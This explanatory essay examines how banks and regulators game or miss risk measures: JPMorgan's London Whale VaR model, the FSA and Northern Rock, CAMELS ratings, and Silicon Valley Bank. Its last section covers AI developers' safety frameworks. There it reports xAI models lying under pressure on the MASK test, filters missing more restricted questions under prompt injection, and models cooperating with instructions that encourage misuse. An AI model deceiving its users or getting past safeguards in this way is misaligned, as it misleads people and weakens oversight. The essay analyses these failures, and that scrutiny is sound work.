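
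Honest banks also disagree about risk. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues studied the same kind of report to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. They traced differences in the banks' estimates partly to their models and partly to private information or incentives. They also found that loans with more disagreement from these sources carried higher interest rates, even after allowing for the risk of the borrower and the loan. Disagreement alone is therefore poor evidence of gaming. The better evidence is that banks' estimates are lower where they most need them to be.

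The Basel Committee measured how much banks' models can differ by giving large banks identical hypothetical portfolios, and published the results in 2013. For one diversified trading portfolio, the strictest bank's models would have required more than twice as much capital as the most lenient bank's. Part of the difference in trading results arose because supervisors apply different multipliers to different banks. For loans, the Committee estimated that differences between models could move a capital ratio of 10 per cent by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although most of the 32 banks were within one point. Because the portfolios were hypothetical, no bank could save capital by reporting low figures, so the tests are better evidence of how far banks could game the rules than of how far they do.

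### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on trades made by its London staff. They had expanded these positions after the bank halved its estimate of the risk. The traders worked for the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank did not need for lending. They held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Other traders called one of them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because of the size of his positions.

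In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate required capital. According to a letter from Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the losses, the traders estimated that selling enough positions to do this would cost $400 million to $516 million (*Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013)). On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading, sent the head of the office a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. Of that, $7 billion would come from changes to models and $2 billion from actual reductions in the trading book.

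According to the subcommittee's staff report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, wrote the new VaR model in about two months. He had never designed one before and said he felt "rushed". He described the model as conservative and expected it to give higher results than the old one, but it generally gave lower ones. He told the investigators that he did not know exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model.

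On 9 January 2012 the office's VaR was $88 million against a limit of $95 million, and the whole bank's was $123 million against a limit of $125 million. Later that month the office broke both limits for four days in a row. Staff hurried the new model through approval instead of reducing the positions, telling colleagues that it should cut the VaR by 44 per cent. JPMorgan's own Model Review Group approved it with questions about how it worked still unresolved. On its first day the model cut the office's VaR by 50 per cent, and both the office and the bank were well inside their limits again.

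Over the first three months of 2012 the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. The old model would have shown the larger portfolio breaking both limits. In May the bank withdrew the new model and restored the old one, which nearly doubled the reported figure. Part of the error arose because staff had typed trading data into spreadsheets by hand and the formulas linking the spreadsheets contained mistakes.

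These limits were JPMorgan's own. The model approved in January measured VaR at a 95 per cent level, for managers and investors. Hagan had derived it from a 99 per cent model intended for the capital calculation, so the two models shared a design and a purpose.

The traders had some reason to distrust the old model. At a 95 per cent level, losses should exceed VaR on about 12 days a year, but according to Hagan they had never exceeded it in the previous year. If the model had been correct and the days independent, the chance of that would have been about three in a million. The old model probably overstated the risk in 2011, but when the subcommittee compared the two models over the following months, the old one was much more accurate. The mistake was to adopt the new model in the week when it was most convenient, without first running the two side by side for several months, as the bank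 normally did.

Another of the bank's models estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe stress. At the end of February, its estimate for the office was $6.3 billion, almost exactly the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The warning came early enough to act on, because the office made many of its largest trades in the second half of March.

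In March Hagan also proposed dividing the positions between two trading books, which had different capital formulas, to produce the lowest capital charge. He called the capital calculation an "immensely arbitrary and complicated formula" and did not consider his proposal an abuse. Colleagues told him not to put such ideas in writing. The bank then let the office choose the initial division to minimise the charge. Nobody had to report a false number, because the rules let the bank classify its own positions.

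The traders also hid losses by valuing their positions generously. A derivative that seldom changes hands has a range of offers rather than a single price, and bank policy allowed any value within that range. The traders moved their valuations from the middle of the range towards its favourable end. The bank's controller found that this had reduced the reported losses by $512 million, but still accepted the values as "consistent with industry practices". Other banks noticed because JPMorgan's investment bank was valuing the same contracts differently. The resulting disputes peaked at $690 million. In July JPMorgan added $660 million to its first-quarter losses.

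American rules require a bank to get written approval from its regulator before it uses a model to calculate capital. The regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), examined the bank's models after the losses and found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models its own reviewers had rejected. The reviewers had never finished assessing the investment office's previous capital model because its developers had not sent the documents, but the office had used it for several years anyway. The subcommittee's report criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). Levin noted that JPMorgan's published VaR halved, nearly doubled and then fell by a fifth within a year, and that no regulator objected at the time.

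### Floors, simple ratios and their own weaknesses

Levin wanted regulators to limit banks' discretion and steer them towards standardised models. Standardised methods let a supervisor compare banks directly and stop banks from choosing convenient assumptions. They also bring back crude fixed weights, which let a bank earn more without holding more capital by lending to the riskiest borrowers in each category. If every bank uses the same model, its errors will affect them all.

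The final part of the Basel III reforms, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, keeps internal models but limits how far they can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Under the *output floor*, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure that the standardised methods give. If those methods give £100 billion and the bank's own models give £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion, so at 8 per cent it needs £5.8 billion of capital instead of £4.8 billion. Lowering the models' figure further, to £50 billion, would not reduce the requirement. But a bank whose models give £85 billion can still reduce its requirement by lowering that figure to the floor. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans really are much safer than average.

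Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, made a more radical case for simplicity in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, without solving the physics, and Haldane argued that regulators should also rely on simple rules. Models with many parameters and a short data history tend to fit chance patterns in that data. He and his colleague Vasileios Madouros found that, among about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, the *leverage ratio* (capital divided by total assets, with no risk weights) distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did.

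That comparison overstates the leverage ratio's advantage. Most countries did not enforce a leverage ratio in 2006, so many banks had little reason to manipulate it, but they had spent years improving their risk-weighted ratios. By Goodhart's law, some of the leverage ratio's advantage should disappear once regulators enforce it. Under Basel III's 3 per cent minimum, £100 million of government bonds and £100 million of risky loans each require £3 million of capital, so a bank short of capital has a reason to sell the bonds and keep the loans. A bank can also shrink its balance sheet temporarily. Before its collapse in 2008, Lehman Brothers lowered its reported leverage at the end of a quarter by using a transaction known as Repo 105 to move about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet, then took them back days later.

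Using both ratios makes each harder to game. A bank that swaps safe assets for risky ones raises its risk-weighted requirement. Lowering its risk estimates does not reduce its leverage requirement, which depends on total assets. Supervisors can also require extra capital based on their own judgement of a bank. Basel III combines both ratios with this judgement, but it has the complexity that Haldane criticised.

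Governments have been slow to adopt the 2017 package. The European Union began applying most of it in January 2025 and is raising the floor in stages until 2030, but it has twice postponed the new rules on trading risk, most recently to January 2027. The Bank of England chose January 2027 for most of the British version and planned to delay the new rules for internal trading models until 2028. In July 2023, American regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own models for loan losses at all. Banks campaigned against the extra capital the full proposal would require, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve promised a milder version. In November 2025, American regulators loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks, arguing that it discouraged them from trading and holding safe government bonds.

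## Bank supervision by judgement: the FSA, CAMELS ratings and Silicon Valley Bank

A bank can meet every capital rule and still fail if its managers take foolish risks or its lenders all want their money back at once. So governments also employ supervisors, who read a bank's records, question its managers and judge how they run it. Britain relied heavily on such judgements before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and American examiners summarise theirs in a confidential grade for each bank.

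### The FSA's principles

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms from 2001 to 2013. Its rulebook rested on eleven short Principles for Businesses, one of which required firms to treat their customers fairly. The rulebook also contained detailed rules and still ran to several thousand pages (Black 2008, *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*).

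In 2007 the FSA announced that it would rely more on the principles. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, gives its reasons in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010). Detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products, and they quickly went out of date as the market changed. Senior managers and small firms found the rules hard to navigate. The rules also encouraged firms to follow their wording and ignore their purpose. Politics also mattered, because London was competing with New York for financial business and politicians liked to advertise light regulation.

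Black argues that outcomes such as acting with integrity are "far harder to game" than precise targets like those in English hospitals. The FSA's programme on treating customers fairly, which began in 2006, gives her some support. Firms had to show that they achieved six outcomes at every stage, from product design to after-sales service. Some offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that their products were suitable. The FSA rejected this, because customers who cannot understand a product may be satisfied with one that is wrong for them. If the FSA had instead set a target of 90 per cent satisfaction, a firm with charming salespeople could have met it while selling bad pensions.

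To reject the surveys, officials had to understand the products and have enough backing to argue with the firms. They had both when dealing with sales to the public, but the FSA treated large banks much more gently. Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told MPs that supervisors had checked whether banks had the right procedures and reporting lines, and had left business strategy to the managers. He said politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive rather than to look harder at how banks made their money.

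### Northern Rock

Northern Rock had grown into Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by relying on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions instead of customers' savings, according to an American embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*. In August 2007 that lending dried up. Northern Rock turned to the Bank of England for help, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* describes this as the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The MPs put most of the blame on the directors but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

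The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. Supervisors were supposed to keep in "close and continuous" contact, but *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that they held only eight meetings with the bank, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the 2007 meetings took place on a single day and the other two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings in the same part of that year.

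The auditors could not find out what the supervisors had discussed. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that they found agendas for five of the meetings but a typed record of only part of one. Staff had also failed to keep formal records of key meetings before the bank's full review in February 2006. After that review, FSA managers decided to wait three years before the next, although the supervisors had proposed two. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, later told MPs that the three-year interval was inadequate (Accountancy Age, *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*).

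Until February 2007 the teams responsible for Northern Rock mainly supervised insurers. The FSA did not require them to give its risk panel any developed financial analysis, and they gave it none. A comparison with other banks might have shown how fast Northern Rock was growing, how thin its margins were and how much it depended on the markets. One of the few issues that the FSA did single out for close attention was the finance director's coming retirement, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, the plan for dealing with a firm's main risks. (Black says that the FSA had ranked the bank as relatively low impact, but the FSA's auditors and the press describe it as high impact.)

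Northern Rock did not need to game its supervisors, because they barely looked at it. Its published accounts showed where its funding came from. The auditors' clearest evidence against the FSA was simple counts of meetings, records and years between reviews. A regulator that judges firms by broad principles can therefore still set numerical minimums for its own work. In its press release about the audit, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA promised a minimum number of staff for each high-impact firm. Such minimums are also easy to game, because five meetings held on one day would count as five.

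The auditors considered Northern Rock an extreme case that did not reflect the supervision of other high-impact firms. The FSA's board kept its principles-based approach and said better supervision might not have changed the outcome. The board had an obvious interest in saying so, but it may be right that by the summer of 2007 supervisors could no longer have saved the bank. They had a better chance in 2005 or 2006, when Northern Rock could still have borrowed for longer periods or grown more slowly.

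The capital rules gave no warning either. At the end of June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to use its own models to calculate its capital requirement. This lowered the requirement, and the bank raised its dividend in July. The models estimated losses on mortgages, but the bank ran out of cash while most of its borrowers were still paying.

### Why the approach fell

Black attributes the failure largely to the ideas and politics behind the FSA's approach. Officials believed that markets corrected themselves and that a bank's managers were the best judges of its risks, so they trusted what large firms told them about themselves. After the crisis, Sants said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA began to call itself outcomes-focused, but it kept the eleven principles and mainly changed how it behaved. It increased its supervisory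 staff by 30 per cent and began to question banks' business models. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for senior posts at regulated firms and rejected 25. Black suggests that the old FSA's problem with large banks was "not that the FSA was 'too' principles based", because it had never supervised them the way it supervised sales to the public.

Defenders of principles-based regulation, including some in Canada, where officials were considering a similar system, also blamed weak regulators. The United States fared no better with much more detailed rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission had seven staff to oversee five large investment banks, which it allowed to calculate capital with their own models. The staff completed no inspections in the eighteen months before one of the five, Bear Stearns, collapsed. On this view, a regulator needs enough capable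 staff, its own sources of information and enough independence to doubt what firms tell it. Without these, principles gradually come to mean whatever suits the firms.

This explanation fits Northern Rock well, but it is hard to test, because almost any failed regulator can be said to have lacked capacity. The form of the rules also affects how much capacity a regulator needs. An official with little time or training can compare a leverage ratio with a minimum, but deciding whether a bank's funding is prudent takes an expert. Even some defenders of principles-based regulation would keep capital requirements as fixed rules until regulators understand complex markets better.

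MPs who had investigated Northern Rock drew a similar conclusion in a later report, *Banking Crisis*. It recommended a leverage ratio and other simple rules, with "a more limited role for discretionary judgements". The government that took office in 2010 instead wanted bank supervision to depend more on judgement, and moved it to the Bank of England.

### CAMELS ratings

American bank examiners also rely on judgement, but they have to express it as a number. Their rating system, CAMELS, stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component from 1, the best, to 5, and then give the bank an overall grade on the same scale. A bank with a 2 for everything except management can still receive a 3 overall if the examiners think its managers are a serious enough problem, because the overall grade is not an average.

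A poor CAMELS grade can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium, stop it from buying other banks and bring examiners back sooner. Regulators keep the grade secret, partly because news of a bad one could start a run. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether examiners are lenient, strict or consistent, except when regulators release the files of a failed bank.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used the confidential ratings to check how consistently supervisors rate American banks with state charters. These banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. For many of them, the two take turns leading the examination on a schedule fixed in advance. The lead supervisor therefore changes for reasons unrelated to the bank's condition, so the study comes close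 to the random assignment in Gujarat.

Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners reversed some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios when federal examiners were in charge. Whether a loan goes bad does not depend on which examiner's turn it is, so federal examiners probably made banks admit to problems that state examiners had let pass. If managers already knew about those problems, the banks were gaming the lenient examiner, but the study cannot show what they knew.

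Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks also failed more often and repaid less of their government aid. This evidence is weaker than that from the rotation, because states with lenient examiners may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the harsher grades were more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues traced the leniency to the weight that state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to a lack of resources. They found no evidence that examiners acted out of self-interest, such as hope of a job at a bank, although subtler kinds of favouritism are harder to rule out.

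As with the waiting times in English hospitals, the researchers could measure the gap only because both examiners used the same scale.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to $211 billion, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds backed by the government. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value because new ones paid more. At the end of that year, the bonds that SVB planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than it had recorded. Its shareholders' equity was about $16 billion, and capital rules did not require it to deduct these losses.

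On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) was SVB's main federal supervisor, so it was reviewing its own work. In the review's cover letter, the Federal Reserve (2023) blames "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" but admits that its supervisors failed to take forceful enough action. Its account shows how slowly they moved:

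| Date | What the Fed's supervisors did |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Moved SVB to the team that supervises large banks |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how SVB planned for a loss of funding |
| May 2022 | Issued findings on its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered its management rating and called its governance deficient |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on its interest-rate models |
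| February 2023 | Briefed the Fed's Board on the effect of rising rates on banks |

From 2017 to 2021 examiners rated SVB's management satisfactory, although they repeatedly noted weak risk management. When it failed, SVB had 31 open findings (formal demands that a bank correct a problem), about three times the average for similar banks. In 2022 supervisors began preparing an informal agreement committing the bank to fix its faults, but they had not completed it when the bank collapsed.

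Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review and partly blamed changes in policy. Congress had relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and the Fed had gone further. The review concluded that the changes had promoted "a less assertive supervisory approach" (Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*). Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. NRC staff had similarly come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing Davis-Besse. The Fed had also cut its supervisory staff by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

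Barr was criticising his predecessor's policies, so his explanation needs some caution. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes the review's claim that the 2018 reform was to blame, and points instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the bank regulation blogger bankregblog, describes the review's conclusions about the change in supervisors' attitude as its most interesting but also its "most nebulous". Interviews can show that staff felt discouraged, but not how they would have treated SVB under another policy.

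### A safer bank on paper

SVB had internal limits on how much a rise in interest rates could reduce its economic value, which is roughly the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, so the longer the bank assumes they will stay, the more they offset its losses on bonds in this calculation.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. If its bonds lose 6 per cent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, a two-point rise costs it $12 billion. If the deposits have an average life of one year, the rise reduces the value of that liability by about 2 per cent, or $1.8 billion. The net loss is $10.2 billion, more than all the equity. If an analyst changes the average life to four years, the deposits offset $7.2 billion and the net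 loss falls to $4.8 billion. The bank still has the same bonds and the same depositors. (The figures are invented, and the calculation is a first approximation.)

SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022. Its modelled interest-rate risk exceeded its limits, so it assumed that its deposits would stay longer. The Fed's reviewers found that this change was poorly supported and reduced the measured risk without reducing the real risk. SVB also adopted less demanding assumptions in its tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding. In the same year it removed hedges against rising rates because it was more worried about its profits if rates fell.

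The limits were the bank's own, like those that JPMorgan's traders escaped with a new model. But nobody outside SVB could observe how long its deposits would stay, and an analyst could defend a range of assumptions from past behaviour. The depositors were unusual, however, because many were start-ups that took advice from the same few investors, and most held far more than the insured limit of $250,000. They therefore had strong reason to leave together, and a supervisor could have rejected the new assumption on these grounds without any calculation. The Fed's supervisors did not challenge the bank's interest-rate modelling until November, seven months after the change.

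### Failing to see or failing to act

Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reports that supervisors misjudged SVB's problems and acted too slowly once these were clear. The balance between these failures differed by risk. On governance and funding plans, supervisors saw the weaknesses and issued findings, but did not make the bank correct them in time. On interest rates, examiners noted deficiencies in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no finding until November 2022, and they still rated the bank's sensitivity to market risk as satisfactory. They were planning to lower that rating when the bank failed.

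The supervisors' larger failure was therefore that they did not act. They had most of the relevant facts, and the bank's published accounts showed the losses on its bonds. But they missed how the facts fitted together. The bank could survive large losses on bonds only if depositors stayed, and SVB's depositors were likely to leave. Hindsight makes this combination look more obvious than it was, since many banks had losses on bonds in 2022, and many large banks have unresolved supervisory findings for years without failing.

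Some numerical rules would have forced an earlier response. The *liquidity coverage ratio* requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals. After the 2018 reform, the Fed exempted banks like SVB. Its reviewers calculated that under the previous rule SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the required assets in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. Meeting the requirement would not have covered the withdrawals of 9 March, but a published shortfall would have put pressure on the bank months earlier. SVB's capital ratios, by contrast, were well above the minimum, so a regulator watching only those would have seen no reason to act.

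Another possible remedy is an automatic penalty if a finding remains open for, say, a year. Supervisors would then not have to persuade their colleagues before acting. But the bank would press them to close findings early, and they might issue fewer. A rule against approving an aircraft with open hazards creates a similar incentive to shorten the list. The Fed's inspector general proposed more judgement instead. Its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance telling supervisors to consider risks that had not yet materialised as well as financial indicators.

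### Limiting supervisors to material financial risk

One critic of the Fed drew a different lesson from the 31 findings. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), he said that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting". He wanted examiners to concentrate on the core financial risks that had destroyed SVB, and doubted that tougher supervision or more rules would be enough. The record partly supports him, since supervisors issued many findings about governance, planning and internal audit before they issued one about interest-rate models.

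Michelle Bowman, who took over from Barr as vice chair for supervision in June 2025, has built much of her policy on this argument. In November 2025 the Fed told its supervisors to prioritize material financial risks and not be distracted by paperwork and procedures. In October the OCC and the FDIC had proposed a rule setting a similar limit. Under it, examiners could generally call a practice unsafe or issue a formal finding only if it had materially harmed the bank's finances, was likely to do so, or broke the law. The agencies have also told examiners to stop considering *reputation risk*, the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank. Supporters of the change say officials used this vague category to push banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers.

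The Fed grades the parent companies of large banks on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Bowman's main evidence is that about two-thirds of them did not count as "well managed", even though most met the Fed's expectations on capital and liquidity. She took this as a sign that examiners gave too much weight to matters unrelated to financial strength. It could also mean that examiners notice bad management before it affects the finances, as they should.

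In November 2025 the Fed changed its definition of "well managed" to allow one deficient grade out of three, unless that grade is the lowest possible. In August 2022, seven months before the collapse, SVB's parent had a deficient grade for governance and acceptable grades for the rest, so it would have qualified under the new definition. Supporters of the change can fairly reply that the old definition did not prevent the collapse.

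Barr, who remained on the Fed's Board, opposed these changes. He argued that examiners must press banks to fix weaknesses before the damage appears in their accounts, and that the new limits would make examiners hesitate. The Fed also planned to cut the Board's supervisory staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Bowman's supporters think fewer supervisors are enough if they concentrate on what matters. The FSA had also believed it needed fewer but better supervisors, and it reduced the department responsible for its largest banks by 20 people in the four years before its audit.

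The regulators want to revise CAMELS along the same lines and give less weight to management, the component that depends most on opinion. The inconsistency that Agarwal and colleagues found is a good reason to make the grades more precise. But examiners marked SVB down on management, while its grade for market risk stayed satisfactory. A formula based on the financial components would have given the bank a higher rating in its last months, unless the revision also changed how examiners assess those components.

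A test of material harm also requires an examiner to show how large the damage could be before issuing a finding. The bank can dispute that estimate, and much of the evidence for it comes from the bank's own models. SVB's new assumption about its deposits made the potential damage look smaller, so under the proposed test the same change could have helped the bank avoid a finding as well as a breach of its own limits. To prevent this, examiners would need to estimate the risk independently or apply standard assumptions about deposits to every bank.

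## AI developers' safety frameworks: numerical thresholds and reasoned judgement

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly supervise themselves. Since September 2023 they have published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but the developer still writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. By contrast, a bank that uses its own risk model has to put the results into a formula that regulators wrote.

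### From a test to a safeguard

The developer first describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. It then sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and tests its models against it. Testers usually switch off the safeguards first, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to restrict what users can do with it and protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. According to METR's survey, nine of the twelve companies described conditions for halting a release, and eight described conditions for halting development.

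These are examples of what the frameworks contained at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Threshold or limit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
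| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a listed scenario that could end in catastrophe |
| Microsoft | Four levels of risk, from low to critical, each described in words |
| xAI | The model must lie on fewer than half the questions in a named test, and answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry |

Only xAI's entry contains a pass mark. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names xAI and a smaller company, Magic, as the two that relied heavily on *benchmarks*, which are standard, scored sets of test questions. Microsoft chose descriptions in words because they allow flexibility while people are still learning about the risks.

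Most of the other thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". Suppose novices complete 25 per cent of the steps in a laboratory exercise without a model and 40 per cent with one. One expert could call this meaningful help, and another could say that the novices still failed. The developer can measure the difference precisely, but has to judge whether it crosses the threshold.

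### xAI's pass marks

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published both its limits and its results, so outsiders can compare the two. In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) left the limits blank. For a test of practical virology it printed "X%", with 15 per cent as an example, beside the average expert's score of 22.1 per cent. In July the company released its model Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The finished framework and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety, are both dated 20 August.

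xAI's finished framework set a limit on dishonesty, measured by the MASK benchmark. Testers question the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what it treats as true. The score is the share of all questions on which the model gives consistent neutral answers but contradicts them under pressure. xAI would release a model only if its score was below 50 per cent. Grok 4 scored 43 per cent, so xAI could already see that its main model met the limit when it published the framework. Norwegian oil companies could likewise choose risk criteria that their usual designs already satisfied.

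The formula can give a model a lower score without the model becoming more honest, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model gives consistent neutral answers to 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicts itself under pressure on 450 of them. Its score is 45 per cent. If a later version is consistent on only 700 questions but contradicts itself on the same share of them, its score falls to about 39 per cent because it is less consistent.

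These are the scores in xAI's later model cards, with Grok 4 for comparison:

| Date of card | Model | Dishonesty score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% |
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% |
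| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% (modified test) |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% (new grading) |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% (new grading) |

xAI exceeded its limit within a week. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, the company reported the score of 71.9 per cent and said that it raised no serious concerns, because the model was for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. Earlier in the same card, it had explained that it ran the dishonesty test because people could use the model for general conversation. In September it released Grok 4 Fast, which scored 63 per cent when it answered without reasoning first. Neither card mentions the limit.

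### Scores just under the limit

Grok 4.1 came closest to the limit without exceeding it. MASK has 1,000 questions, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). If they are a fair sample of the situations that matter, a model with a true rate of exactly 50 per cent would score 49 per cent or lower about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence that Grok 4.1's true rate is within the limit.

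The scores are also weak evidence of gaming. Three of the six on the original test fell between 46 and 49 per cent, a pattern similar to the Gujarat pollution readings that clustered just below the legal limit. But the limit was close to Grok 4's score, and models from one company, trained in similar ways, tend to score alike. xAI also published the other two scores after Grok 4's, which were far above the limit and which a company manipulating results to pass would have changed or withheld first.

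xAI also had an easy way to lower its scores and did not use it. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reported that a short instruction to answer truthfully cut the dishonesty score from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 per cent without. The version that customers received did not contain this instruction. (Elsewhere in the card, xAI says that it did adopt the measure, so the document contradicts itself.) Adding a few sentences to the model's standing instructions would have taken the reasoning version well clear of the limit.

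The most likely explanation is that the limit put little pressure on the company. Goodhart's law applies to measures that bring rewards or punishments, and nobody punished xAI for scoring 71.9 per cent. A limit with no consequences gives a firm no reason to game it or to be safe.

The limit did allow outsiders to criticise xAI. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out the breach within about two weeks of the framework's publication. The essay also argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of an AI system catastrophically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. That criticism is largely fair, because pressing a model to give false answers is at best a rough test of whether it would deceive its developers unprompted, and a limit that allows lies on almost half the questions is lax. But whatever readers thought of the test, they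 could see that 71.9 was above the limit of 50.

xAI's other pass mark was harder to check. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) said it would release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For Grok 4.1, the filter that screens users' questions missed 3 per cent of those on restricted biology. When the questioner added a *prompt injection*, text designed to get a request past the safeguards, it missed 20 per cent. On that evidence the model passes if attacks do not count and may fail if they do, and xAI's framework does not settle the matter. (The model itself may refuse some of the questions that the filter misses.)

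The questions were also xAI's own, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI admitted an error in a related test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Earlier cards had reported results only for the English questions, although the set covered several languages. The new card reported that 5 to 7 per cent of the harmful requests were answered, whereas the previous two had reported almost none. xAI deserves credit for the correction, because outsiders could not have found the mistake from the earlier scores alone.

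### How the limit disappeared

In April 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty score of 27 per cent on a modified version of MASK, without describing the modification. xAI thought the model might have become more honest because it followed instructions better, and attributed a new weakness to the same improvement in following instructions. When testers gave the model standing instructions that encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32 per cent of cases, against 16 per cent for Grok 4. The measure with a pass mark therefore improved while one without got worse. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when effort shifts towards what is measured, but here a single change in training may have caused both results without anyone favouring the test.

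xAI then removed the pass marks. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) refers to tiers of risk and safety margins but gives no figures for them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which the company issued under its new trading name SpaceXAI, reported a dishonesty score of 0.67 per cent and described it as an indicator for release decisions, not a pass-or-fail result.

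The figure came from a new version of the test, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is sensible because a model that plays a dishonest salesman at the user's request deceives nobody, but somebody has to decide which role-play is obvious. None of the cards gives one model's score under both kinds of grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 27 per cent to 0.67 per cent came from better behaviour and how much from the new grading. JPMorgan likewise failed to give figures under both methods when it changed its risk model.

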